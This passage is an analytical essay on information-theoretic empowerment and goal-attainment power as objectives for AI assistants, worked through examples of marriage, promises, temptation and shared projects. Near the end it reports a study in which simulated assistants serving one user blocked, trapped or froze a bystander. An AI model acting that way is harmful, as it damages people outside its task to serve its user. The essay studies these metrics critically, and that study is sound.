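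With Carter's grid, nobody has to judge whether a husband matters more than a car, but the grid is still not neutral between ways of life. Weddings to Ben and to somebody else would fill nearly the same region of the same church, while trips to H and K would fill quite different regions, so the car probably adds more than the husband. Since nobody could measure all these regions, Carter suggests using the market value of a person's possessions and skills as a rough indicator, which would bring back the advantage of money.

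Cote prefers to describe options at whatever level of detail suits the purpose. Someone interested in political liberty needs to know whether a citizen can criticize the government, but doesn't need to count every sentence the citizen could utter. Cote concedes that this makes the description value-laden but doesn't think it matters much, because the mathematics for ranking sets of options doesn't require any particular description. That may satisfy a philosopher comparing ranking rules, but an assistant has to use a particular description every time it acts.

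The designer must also decide what counts as being able to do something. Suppose separation is legal but carries a heavy fine. Carter holds that only physical prevention makes people unfree. On his view, Ben's wife is as free to separate as she would be without the fine, even if paying it rules out other things. The political theorist Felix Oppenheim held that punishment can also make people unfree, and that unfreedom comes in degrees.

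Heitzig and Potham handle this differently for machines than for people. Once their machine has made a commitment, it can choose only from the actions it has promised to choose from, and an appendix defines different histories of commitment as different states. This is meant to let people rely on the machine's promises. A designer could treat wedding vows the same way, but the scheme doesn't require it.

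### Reaching a goal and keeping it

Most people who marry also want to stay married, which is harder to express as a set of states. Heitzig and Potham's main formula gives full credit for a goal as soon as it is reached, so a bride whose goal is to be married to Ben attains it at the ceremony. If Ben leaves a week later, her power in later years falls, because marriage to him is no longer among the goals she can attain. But that is one goal among many, and the formula gives no separate credit for staying married.

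"Married to Ben for forty years" can be a goal only if the state includes how long the marriage has lasted. Even then, it adds little unless the planning horizon is long. For a newlywed who would certainly succeed if she tried, the capability is $\gamma_h^{40}$, where $\gamma_h$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma_h$ is 0.9, the capability is about 0.015, and its square adds about 0.0002 of a goal. If $\gamma_h$ is 0.99, the square adds about 0.45.

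The earlier anniversaries would count as well. With a discount factor of 0.9, a marriage that can last indefinitely adds up to

$$\sum_{k\ge 0} \gamma_h^{2k} = \frac{1}{1-0.81} \approx 5.3$$

goals, where a marriage without dates was only one. A designer who recorded the length of marriages and nothing else would therefore be favoring marriage. If the description also included how long people had been single, or had lived in H, those would gain in the same way.

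Heitzig and Potham's framework already includes some of this. They assume for simplicity that no state ever recurs, so being married to Ben next year is a different state from being married to him now. But someone who left him and came back could be in the same state as someone who never left. An appendix offers a variant that would distinguish the two. It drops the separate list of goals, which the designer might get wrong or somebody might manipulate, and makes every possible continuation of a person's path a goal, so forty unbroken years with Ben would count automatically. Where only one path leads to each state, the variant simply makes every state a goal.

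But every other path would count too. In the version of the eight towns that records only the town and whether a person is married, the single person has 609 possible histories over the next three years and the married person has 105. Ignoring discounting, the single person leads by about 2.5 bits, although the two tie if one counts only where they could end up. The lead grows with the horizon, from 1.6 bits over one year to 2.3 over two and 2.5 over three. Moving from H to K and back is one history, moving from K to H and back is another, and each counts as much as a faithful marriage of the same length. This variant gives constancy a place in the count, but it assumes that every way of spending the years is equally worth having available.

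### Weighting options by how different they are

Counting seems wrong in these examples partly because so many of the options are alike. In two standard illustrations that Cote discusses, a shopper with 21 brands of detergent does not seem much freer than one with seven, and a choice between a car and a train seems to offer more than a choice between a red car and a blue one. Carter answers that the two cars would cover the same stretch of road, and that the metric should count the overlap only once.

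Cote replies that physical overlap is a poor guide to similarity. The pizzerias in an Italian city hardly overlap, since they have different buildings and chairs, but they are similar options because they all serve pizza. Watching a film, grading essays and playing chess are very different activities, but someone can do all three at a computer while barely moving.

Another approach starts with judgments of how dissimilar the options are. Under one rule that seems natural, a new option adds more freedom the less it resembles the closest one already available. Martin van Hees proved that no consistent ranking can follow this rule once there are at least four options.

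Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's theory of diversity avoids the inconsistency by working with attributes. Each attribute $a$ has a weight $\lambda_a$, and the diversity of a set of options $S$ is

$$D(S) = \sum_{a \,\text{present in}\, S} \lambda_a.$$

An attribute counts only once, no matter how many options share it. If traveling by car and traveling by train each have a weight of 1, and each car color has a weight of 0.1, a red car and a blue car together score 1.2, while a red car and a train score 2.1.

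To apply the same method to Ben, we can give each town and each marital status a weight of 1, and each of the eighty other partners a weight of 0.01. After two years, the single person can reach every town, both marital statuses and all eighty partners, for a total of 10.8. Ben's wife can reach every town, both marital statuses, ten of the other partners and Ben, for a total of 10.1 plus Ben's weight. If Ben has the same weight as the other partners, her total is lower than the single person's. It is higher only if his weight is more than 0.7, which is seventy times the weight of any other partner.

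This improves on the raw count because it isolates what the two sides would disagree about. Someone attached to Ben would presumably give him far more than 0.7, but an assistant that makes no assumptions about what its user values has no grounds for giving him more than 0.01. To use diversity weighting, someone has to decide which differences matter and by how much, and here the answer depends on who decides.

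### Letting a model learn the categories

Heitzig and Potham hope that designers will not have to write the list of goals. They suggest deriving it from what large language models have learned about the world and the goals people commonly have. This would mostly require statistics about people in general and no data about the particular user. They think this would reduce the risk from a wrong model of that user's goals.

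The approach assumes that the distinctions people often make in writing are the ones worth counting. That is reasonable for marriage and detergent, but it works badly for attachment, which is always to something particular. Many people want to be married, but perhaps only one wants to be married to this Ben. A list of common goals would probably resemble the second row of the table, in which Ben's wife can replace him without loss. It might also divide some lives more finely than others, because writers have names for thousands of careers and destinations but probably far fewer for ways of spending a year on the same farm.

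A commenter on Cannell's essay doubts that a machine's learned concept of empowerment would be reliable in unfamiliar cases, because it would consist largely of associations with everyday examples. The commenter's own concept fails on the question of how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. The proposed solution is for people to write down a formula and train the machine on it with many worked examples, but the formula would still need a list of states.

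Heitzig and Potham also warn that problems in training the world model, choosing its level of detail or choosing the goals could lead to a "convenient" but inaccurate model and to wishful thinking. It would be much easier to raise a user's score by dividing their present options more finely than by giving them new ones.

### Options people have reason to value

Suppose Ben's wife prefers him to a man called Carl. Is she better off if she can choose between them than if she can have only Ben? Barberà and colleagues show that the answer depends on what the set of options is for. If only her final choice matters, Carl adds nothing. If she may change her mind, or Ben may become unavailable, having Carl as an option is a kind of insurance. If freedom of choice is valuable in itself, she gains from having both options. If chance will decide which of them she gets, she would be better off without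 Carl as an option.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen ties freedom to what people value and have reason to value, so an option nobody could sensibly want should not add much to freedom. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, study a rule that can express a related idea. The rule can start from a list of preference orderings, each ranking all the options. An option is "essential" in a set if at least one ordering ranks it first there. To compare two people, the rule pools the options either can reach, finds the essential ones in that pool and checks who can reach more of them.

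The result depends on whose preferences are on the list:

- If the list contains only the wife's present preferences, and she most wants to live with Ben in H, that is the one essential option. She can reach it and the single person can't, so she leads by 1 to 0.
- If it also contains another side of her, which would like to live alone in K, there are two essential options. She leads by 2 to 1.
- If it contains every preference that a reasonable person might have, all eighty other partners are probably somebody's first choice. When every option is essential, the rule reduces to plain counting, and after two years the single person leads by 98 to 20.

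The rule's rankings can also form a cycle. Suppose that nobody would choose any of three suitors if Ben were available, but that each would appeal to someone if he were not. Two job offers would each appeal to someone whether or not Ben was available. The three suitors then rank above the two jobs, the two jobs above Ben, and Ben above the three suitors. Puppe and Xu give an abstract example with this structure, and note that their rule ignores how similar the options are.

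Carter, building on an argument by Will Kymlicka, objects to any measure that counts options by their value. If an option counts only because it is valuable, its value is already a reason to provide it, and the total amount of freedom adds no further reason. The objection also applies to an assistant that scores options this way, because if it can tell that life with Ben is worth having, it can protect that life directly, without a score.

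Cote thinks Carter's argument has a gap, and holds that the quality of people's options affects how valuable their freedom is but not how much of it they have. On that view, a neutral count could measure freedom accurately and still be the wrong thing to maximize.

### Control without understanding

Another commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* objects that people may have no idea which of their actions leads to which outcome. If an AI forced someone to sit at a box that encrypted whatever they typed and used the result to determine the fate of the universe, that person would be almost completely in control by the formula.

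If the person types ten letters, there are $26^{10}$ possible sequences, or about 141 trillion. Encryption scrambles a message without losing any of it, so each sequence can lead to a different future, and the typist's empowerment is $\log_2 26^{10}$, or 47 bits. Mutual information requires only that somebody with the encryption key could work out from the future what the person typed, so the typist doesn't need to know what any letter will do.

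Better descriptions of the outcomes would not solve this. The futures could be very different from one another, so diversity weighting would still give the box a high score. Even if people had reason to value every one of those futures, the typist would still be choosing blindly.

Goal-attainment power does much better, because a typist who wanted one particular future could only guess, with one chance in $26^{10}$ of getting it. With one goal for each future and an exponent of 2, the score is −47 bits. But this works only if the model of the typist includes their ignorance. In a model where they could break the code, the score would be +47 bits. Using this remedy also means assuming that control matters only when people can use it to get what they want.

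The commenter's second objection bears more directly on commitment. People sometimes want less power, so the box would score higher than a world that suited the person better. They may want others to have some power, or know that power would corrupt them, or want to be unable to destroy the sun with a typo. Heitzig and Potham's machine could allow for the typo, since they expect it to withhold dangerous means from people who would probably harm themselves. But someone who thought nobody should have a certain power, and gave it up even though they would never misuse it, would still lose a goal.

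## When can binding oneself raise the score?

The commitments discussed so far mostly lowered the score of the person who made them. But a promise also affects what other people can do. Suppose Ruth's barn needs a new roof, which takes two people to build, and her neighbor Sam might come over on Saturday to help. If either stays away, the barn stays as it is. The state description records only whether the roof is finished.

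### Two neighbors and a roof

If Sam is equally likely to come or stay away, Ruth can prevent the repair but can't guarantee it. Let $x$ be the probability that she turns up herself. They finish the roof with probability $x/2$, and whenever she turns up, one bit of uncertainty remains about the result. With $h(p)$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no event of probability $p$, her action carries

$$I = h(x/2) - x$$

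bits. This is a standard exercise in information theory. The solution sheet in Imperial College London's *Information Theory* (2009) finds the maximum at $x = 2/5$, which gives $0.722 - 0.4 = 0.32$ bits, or $\log_2 1.25$. If Sam binds himself to come, the result depends on Ruth alone, and she has 1 bit. His promise has roughly tripled her score.

Other people's unpredictability also lowers empowerment in models of groups. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats each agent's actions as a signal to its future state and other agents' actions as noise that reduces its influence. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes earlier studies in which coordinated agents raised their overall empowerment and an unpredictable agent lowered the empowerment of those who had to deal with it. Advance notice helps, but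 less than a promise does. If Sam only told Ruth on Friday whether he was coming, she would have 1 bit in the weeks he was coming and none in the others, for an average of half a bit.

Sam's own score falls to zero. He also had 0.32 bits while he was free to stay away, because he could prevent the repair. Once he binds himself, he has only one possible action and no influence over the result. If Ruth binds herself too, the repair is certain and both of them score zero, even if a finished roof is all either of them wants.

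| Saturday's arrangement | Ruth's empowerment (bits) | Sam's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each comes or stays away at random | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sam has to come, Ruth decides at random | 1 | 0 |
| Both have to come | 0 | 0 |
| Both are sure to come, but either could stay away | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, both people are dependable, though nothing forces them to come. Each gets credit for the other's reliability and for their own unused power to stay away. So if Sam makes a promise that he could break but never would, it raises Ruth's score without lowering his.

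Binding promises can also leave both Sam and Ruth better off if the promises concern different things. Suppose Sam's barn needs a roof as well, and Sunday is free. Without promises, each has 0.32 bits of influence over each roof, or 0.64 bits in all. If Sam binds himself to come on Saturday and Ruth binds herself to come on Sunday, each gives up all influence over the other's roof but gains full control over their own, so each has 1 bit.

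The gain is larger when more people have to cooperate. A string quartet can give a concert only if all four players turn up. If the other three each have a 50% chance of turning up, the cellist has 0.07 bits of influence over whether a concert takes place, or 0.28 bits over four concerts. If instead each player decides whether one of the four concerts takes place, and the others have to play whenever that player wants to, each player has 1 bit.

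But the exchange helps only people who would otherwise let each other down fairly often. If each neighbor comes with probability $q$ when no promise binds them, the other's influence over a roof is

$$\log_2\!\left(1 + q\,(1-q)^{(1-q)/q}\right).$$

At $q = 0.9$ this is 0.76 bits, so two free and fairly dependable neighbors have 1.53 bits each over the weekend. Binding themselves would reduce that to 1 bit. They would break even at about $q = 0.7$. A binding exchange therefore raises empowerment for unreliable people and lowers it for reliable ones, who might be more inclined to make it.

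Goal-attainment power depends on which goals the designer lists. If Ruth's possible goals concern only her own roof, she starts out certain of achieving one goal (no roof) and has an even chance of achieving the other, which again gives $\log_2 1.25$, or 0.32 bits. The exchange raises this to 1 bit. If her possible goals cover both roofs, the exchange lowers her score from 0.64 bits to zero, because she has given up her veto over Sam's roof and the model treats his wishes as a coin toss.

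### Fewer goals, but surer ones

Reliability also matters when only one person's score is at stake. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred exponent of 2 and no discounting, eight goals that someone has an even chance of attaining score

$$\log_2\!\left(8 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^2\right) = \log_2 2 = 1 \text{ bit},$$

the same as two certain goals. With an exponent of 1 they would score 2 bits, and with an exponent of 3 they would score zero, the same as a single certain goal.

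Suppose an unattached man could start any of eight long ventures, such as raising a child or running a farm. Each needs a partner, and he has an even chance of finding one who stays to the end. A married man's wife is sure to stay but would try only two of the eight. Both men score 1 bit. If she would try a third, the married man would score higher, at 1.58 bits.

This follows from one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, reliability preference. If some probability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, the person's power must rise. Moving from chances of 0.5 and 0.5 to chances of 0.8 and 0.2 raises the sum of squares from 0.5 to 0.68. Commitments often involve this kind of trade. Channel capacity doesn't satisfy this axiom. If both men always attempt one of their ventures, and all failures look alike, the unattached man's empowerment is 1.5 bits and the married man's is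 1 bit.

The two scores can disagree even more sharply. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a robot decides what a person can influence over three steps. Under one policy, the person can flip one of seven switches, or none, at each step, but the robot blocks all four of the goals the person might have. This allows $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Under the other policy, the switches don't work, but the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none. This allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized empowerment would choose the first policy and leave the person unable to attain any of the goals. The paper also proves that high goal-attainment power guarantees a certain minimum of empowerment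 if no two goals can be satisfied at once, but the example shows that high empowerment doesn't guarantee any goal-attainment power.

A monastic rule that fixes meals, clothes and hours removes many distinguishable outcomes. If most of those outcomes matter as little as the switches, and the rule makes a few important goals easier to attain, goal-attainment power can rise while empowerment falls.

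Marriage may work like this too. The Prindle Institute's *Why Would Anyone Marry?* calls it a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a plan harder to abandon. Because leaving is hard, spouses have more reason to compromise and can more safely invest in things that are valuable only within the marriage. Suppose a couple has four possible ten-year ventures, each of which needs both of them. Where separation is easy, each spouse has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, so each faces a probability of about 0.6 that the other will stay all ten years. The four ventures together then count as 1.43 goals. The option of separating adds one more, for a score of 1.28 bits. If neither could leave, they would lose that option, but all four ventures would be certain and the score would be 2 bits.

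This is probably the best argument that such a metric can favor a vow, and it includes what the person making the vow gives up. But the result depends on how heavily the metric discounts the future. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, ventures that take ten years add so little that binding the couple would lower the score. The argument also assumes that both spouses cooperate. The Prindle Institute compares marriage to being handcuffed to somebody, which encourages compromise if the other person is reasonable and is a serious problem if not. Someone bound to a spouse who refuses all four ventures has given up the option of leaving and gained nothing in return.

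### A robot that binds itself

Heitzig and Potham derive from their objective a reason for the robot, rather than the human, to commit itself. In their Proposition 9, the robot can bind itself at the start to any fixed rule for what it will do in each situation. The only human plans perfectly given her beliefs, thinks the robot might do anything it has not ruled out, and has no possible goals that concern whether it commits. Under these conditions, a robot that fully maximizes the objective can never do better than to bind itself to the rule it would have followed anyway, and in most cases every alternative is worse.

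The proof compares the human's position with and without the commitment. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, so any plan works as well with the commitment as without it. With the commitment, however, her beliefs about the robot are correct, so she can choose the plan that is really best for each possible goal. None of her chances of attaining a goal falls, and generally some rise. The robot's objective increases with each of those chances, so it rises too.

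Suppose a driverless car has two unlabeled buttons, one for the clinic and one for the market. A passenger has to guess which to press, so she has an even chance of reaching the destination she wants, and her goal-attainment power is −1 bit. If the car commits to accurate labels, she can reach either destination with certainty, and her goal-attainment power rises to 1 bit. The labels don't change where each button takes her, so her empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

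Heitzig and Potham conclude that an empowerment-maximizing robot would have no reason to make commitments, because it would not model what people believe. That is right about the car, where the commitment changes only what the passenger knows. But Sam's promise changes what he does, so it affects the empowerment score. A robot that behaved as erratically as Sam could likewise raise people's empowerment by binding itself to behave predictably.

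A robot can't explain every detail of a complicated rule to a person, so Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot with only a few buttons to label. They suggest that it sort the person's possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons, find the behavior that best serves each group, and assign each behavior to a button.

Heitzig and Potham's earlier version of the proposal gave the robot an incentive to commit by assuming that people expect the worst from anything the robot has not ruled out. They explain that they made this assumption to encourage commitment, not because it was realistic. The later version needs only some uncertainty about what the robot will do, and this weaker assumption makes the result more convincing.

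In both versions, the robot makes the promise and the human's score rises. The objective adds up only human power, so the options the robot gives up don't lower the total. When one human makes a promise to another, both have scores, and the promiser's may fall because of the options given up. Proposition 9 also doesn't cover promises to do something one would not otherwise have done, which are the ones people usually need from each other.

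### When a shorter menu is better

Limiting one's options can also help someone who chooses badly, like the person described earlier whose score was highest with about 19 options. Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 7 gives the general rule. If each of $k$ options attains a different goal, the person picks the wanted one with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1},$$

where $\beta$ (beta) measures how carefully they choose. At $\beta = 0$ they pick at random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfection. With exponent $\zeta$, the score is highest at about

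$$k^* = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

For $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$ this is 6.4, and of the whole numbers, six is best.

| Options | Chance of picking the wanted one | Goal-attainment power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 |

Someone like this who ruled out fourteen of twenty possible careers would raise their score by 0.44 bits. With more than forty options, they would score higher with only one. The result supports trimming a long list more than it supports settling on a single person or vocation, since a single option always scores zero and a few options usually score more. However, someone who would pick the option they want from two less than about 71 percent of the time scores higher with just one. Which option remains doesn't affect the score, because every goal counts equally.

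Economists have studied similar questions by asking how people rank menus, the sets of options they will choose from later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, assumes that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. He also allows two menus combined to be strictly better than either alone, which would make no sense for someone who already knew what they would choose. He shows that people who rank menus this way behave as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes.

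Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate who is undecided between teaching and civil engineering. Suppose she is equally likely to end up preferring either career, and the one she prefers will be worth 10 to her and the other 4. A menu with only one of the careers is worth 7 on average, and a menu with both is worth 10. If she knew that she would always prefer engineering, the option of teaching would add nothing. She would have no reason to give up an option in advance in either case.

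In a deterministic world, empowerment satisfies Kreps's axiom, because adding outcomes never lowers it. It also rises with every new outcome that is distinct in the description, even one Jill would never want, which is more than Kreps's theory requires.

In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) study people who prefer a smaller menu. In the morning, a woman wants a vegetarian lunch, but she knows she will crave a hamburger by noon. She prefers a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish. A restaurant that serves both is worse, even if she resists the hamburger, because resisting takes effort. A restaurant that serves only hamburgers is worst.

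The key axiom, set betweenness, holds that if menu $A$ is at least as good as menu $B$, the combined menu is no better than $A$ and no worse than $B$. Together with more standard axioms, it implies that the value of a menu is

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y).$$

Here $u$ is how much she values a dish when there is no alternative, and $v$ is how much it tempts her. At lunchtime she chooses the dish with the highest $u + v$. The cost of self-control is $v$ for the most tempting dish minus $v$ for the one she chooses.

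Suppose the vegetarian dish has $u = 6$ and $v = 0$, and the hamburger has $u = 2$ and $v = 3$. A restaurant serving only the vegetarian dish is worth 6, and one serving only the hamburger is worth 2. At a restaurant serving both, she chooses the vegetarian dish because its $u + v$ is 6 and the hamburger's is 5, but resisting the hamburger takes away 3, so the restaurant is worth only 3. If the hamburger's $v$ were 5, she would give in and choose it, and the restaurant serving both would be worth 2, the same as the one serving only the hamburger.

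An older theory, which goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955, explained the wish to bind oneself as a response to changing preferences. A woman who rules out a hamburger in the morning is overriding what she will want at lunchtime, and it is hard to judge whether she gains overall. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, her preferences are consistent and she is better off without the temptation, so an assistant that helped her avoid the hamburger would not be siding with one self against another.

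Their axiom, set betweenness, doesn't cover every kind of temptation, as they acknowledge. Someone might resist cake on one menu and wine on another but give in when both are available, which makes the combined menu worse than either. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that a theory should allow for temptations that the axiom excludes. Both sides accept that a smaller menu can be better.

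Goal-attainment power can give credit for removing a temptation, but only if the temptation endangers at least two goals. Suppose a man can gamble whenever he likes, but would succeed only six times in ten if his goal were to keep his savings. Gambling counts as one goal and saving as 0.36, so his score is 0.44 bits. If he asks the local casino to bar him, saving becomes certain but gambling becomes impossible, and his score falls to zero. If gambling also threatened his job, his marriage and his health in the same way, the ban would raise his score from 1.29 bits to 2.

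So the metric can favor a commitment device that protects enough other goals, but it counts the lost chance to gamble as a full loss. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory could favor the ban even if the ban protected only his savings, because the theory accounts for his preference for saving. To make the metric do the same, a designer would have to specify which of the man's possible goals is the temptation, which requires the kind of knowledge about him that these metrics were meant to avoid.

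Every gain described here comes from something the commitment makes easier to attain. If Ruth could hire a roofer who always turned up, Sam's promise would add nothing to her score. If a couple could count on each other just as much without marrying, the vow could only lower their scores, because it would take away the option to leave. Some such couples would still want to make the vow, because they value being bound to each other for its own sake.

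## Should couples, families and communities be counted together?

If Ruth and Sam can rely on each other to turn up on Saturday, each of them can decide whether the barn gets its roof, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. Adding their scores gives 2 bits, which counts the same control twice, because the only possible outcomes are a finished roof and an unfinished one.

Joint empowerment avoids this by treating the pair as one agent, whose action is the combination of what both people do. With $A_1, \dots, A_n$ for the actions of $n$ people and $S'$ for the state that follows,

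$$\mathfrak{E}_J(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S' \mid s).$$

Ruth and Sam's combined actions can lead to two outcomes, so together they have 1 bit of empowerment. If each expects the other to toss a coin, they still have 1 bit together, but their individual scores are 0.32 bits each, and the sum of 0.64 bits is too low instead of too high.

The definition comes from van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. They wanted simulated teammates to respond to one another instead of relying on fixed expectations, so they added an empowerment bonus to the task reward. Measuring each agent's influence on every other agent takes much more computation as teams grow. They proposed joint empowerment as a substitute that needs less computation, not as a measure of how well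 a group's members are doing. Joint empowerment is never lower than any one member's score, and they describe it as the group's empowerment "if seen as a single organism".

Earlier work had already set out how agents share control of one world. According to Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, the amounts of information that two agents send into a shared environment can't add up to more than their combined actions can carry:

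$$R_A + R_B \le I(A,B;S').$$

For the roof, the limit is 1 bit. The joint score is the same whether Ruth has the whole bit, Sam has it, or they take turns deciding.

Capdepuy and colleagues also asked how much agents gain by coordinating. Suppose two neighbors can each bring one load of timber, and the state records only how many loads arrive. If they decide independently, their combined empowerment is at most 1.5 bits. If they coordinate, they can make zero, one and two loads equally likely, which raises the total only to $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. In a computer search of small examples, Capdepuy and colleagues found none in which coordination more than doubled the total.

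Agents can lose more options by being close together than they gain by coordinating. In another of their examples, two agents stand on a row of tiles, and each can step left, step right or stay. If they start far enough apart, they can reach nine combinations of positions, or 3.17 bits. If they start side by side, they block each other and can reach only six combinations, or 2.58 bits. Coordination accounts for just 0.08 of those 2.58 bits.

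### Two lives in eight towns

Counting people together doesn't remove the penalty for sharing a home. Two unattached people who can each live in any of eight towns have 64 combined outcomes, or 6 bits. A couple who always live together have eight outcomes, or 3 bits. A family of five in one house still has 3 bits, while five unattached people would have 15, so the gap widens with every additional member.

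Shared projects could close the gap. The couple need eight times as many outcomes to match the unattached pair, and they would have them if, in any town, they could freely choose whether to carry out each of three projects. But this works only if the projects depend on their being a couple. If two unattached people could do the same projects whenever they lived in the same town, they would have 64 outcomes in shared towns and 56 in separate ones, a total of 120, or 6.91 bits. Adding more projects of this kind would still leave the unattached pair 56 outcomes ahead.

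A joint score also removes the advantage that promises had for individuals. Sam's promise raised Ruth's score because he could no longer let her down. The joint formula already assumes that the two can choose any combination of actions, so if Sam binds himself to come, the pair still have 1 bit, and if Ruth binds herself too, they have none. A promise between members only rules out combinations, so it can't raise their joint score unless it changes what somebody outside the group will do, as when a bank lends only to married couples.

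Jacob Cannell has suggested making room for altruism by having an AI empower humanity more broadly instead of one person. Cannell thought it might be enough to calculate empowerment as if people were a single coordinated agent, but wasn't sure. The assumption of coordination is much harder to accept at that scale. A perfectly coordinated humanity could end every war immediately, so the formula would credit people with a power they don't have.

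Cannell also suggests that the agents that matter may be minds rather than brains. People carry models of those they know, so one person's mind may operate partly in another's brain. On this view, a close couple might be something like one agent. That fits how some attached people describe themselves, but the view gives no rule for deciding where one agent stops and another begins.

### Weighing one person against another

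A designer can also keep the individual scores and add them with different weights. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, did this for a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game. The companion chooses the action with the highest expected value of

$$0.5\,\mathfrak{E}_P + 0.3\,\mathfrak{E}_T + 0.2\,\mathfrak{E}_C,$$

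where $\mathfrak{E}_P$ is the player's empowerment, $\mathfrak{E}_C$ is the companion's own, and $\mathfrak{E}_T$ is the companion's potential influence on what the player perceives.

If the companion were guided only by its own empowerment, it would stay in the middle of a room and avoid narrow corridors, where it has fewer moves. With enough weight on the middle term, it follows the player through the corridor. When both are in danger and the player faces only an injury, the companion saves itself first and then helps, but it gives up its own life if the player would otherwise die.

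The companion accepts a narrower position to stay near the player because it can have influence there. This looks more like attachment than anything an individual score produces, but if a more easily influenced player took over the role, the companion would have at least as much reason to follow that one.

At first the companion tended to stay out of the player's line of fire because it predicted that the player might shoot it. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore removed from its predictions any player action that would probably kill it. They consider some such correction necessary for supportive behavior. Assuming that the player is safe is harmless in a game, but an assistant that assumed the same of a violent husband would overlook the danger to his wife.

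Guckelsberger and colleagues found their weights by experiment, to suit a companion that is supposed to put the player first. In a marriage, the weights would determine whose life comes first. Suppose an assistant gave a husband's empowerment a weight of 0.5 and his wife's 0.2, and left out the influence term. It would favor a move that raised his empowerment by 1 bit and lowered hers by 2, since $0.5 - 0.4$ is positive. A later paper, *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), uses the same approach but reverses the sign on the player's empowerment, which produces enemies instead of companions.

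### A total built from individuals

Heitzig and Potham's total, $P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$, uses no such weights. One axiom, which they call individualism, requires that $P$ depend only on each person's own power. Under another, adding a person with unlimited power must leave the total unchanged, so one person's great power cannot make up for another's helplessness.

The larger $\xi$ is, the more people have to gain before they can make up for the loss of one person's last bit. If everyone starts with 1 bit, no gains to $k$ others are enough as long as

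$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1.$$

$\xi$ would have to be about 6.6 to protect one villager in this way against any gain to the other 99. Heitzig and Potham concede that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but think the idea of minimal individual rights can justify it.

In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of defining any group's collective power by how well its members can attain collective goals, then basing the total on the power of every group as well as every individual. They don't develop this, but a small example shows how it could favor a marriage. Suppose that marrying lowers each spouse's power from 3 bits to 2 and raises the couple's collective power from 1 bit to 3. With $\xi = 1$, the total falls from 2 to 1 if only the individuals are counted, but rises from 0.42 to 0.68 if the couple is counted as a third member.

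It is hard to decide which groups to include. Twenty villagers form more than a million possible groups, most of which mean nothing to anybody. Two strangers with no shared capabilities would count as a very weak group, so the machine would put a high priority on bringing them together. A designer could include only real couples, families and congregations, but would then have to judge which ties are real, and whether a woman who has drifted away from her church still belongs to it.

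### When the assistant serves one person

Most assistants have a single user, and their objective leaves out the people around that user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how this affects a bystander. Each simulated world was a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked toward a goal and received a new one on reaching it. The assistant learned either to raise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

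They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of abilities the assistant might have. The table gives the share in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

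The paper's headline range of 27 to 96 percent covers both the assistant that raises empowerment and the one that infers goals. For the first alone, the range is 27 to 56 percent. The two didn't differ significantly when they could move only nearby boxes, but with greater abilities the goal-inferring assistant did far more damage. Yang and colleagues suspect that it froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with its estimate of how the user would reach the goal. The empowerment-raising assistant already assumed in its calculation that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to intervene.

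The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some toward the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and an assistant that could have moved the box left it there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

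These percentages probably don't carry over to households. The procedure that generated the layouts blocked the user in with boxes and kept the other boxes out of the bystander's path, so the bystander often had more to lose. Any drop counted, however small, and the comparison was with an assistant acting at random, which might free somebody by accident, rather than with no assistant. But the mechanism is quite general. If a husband's assistant found him a better job in another town, it might treat his wife like any other bystander, though her life would change as much as his.

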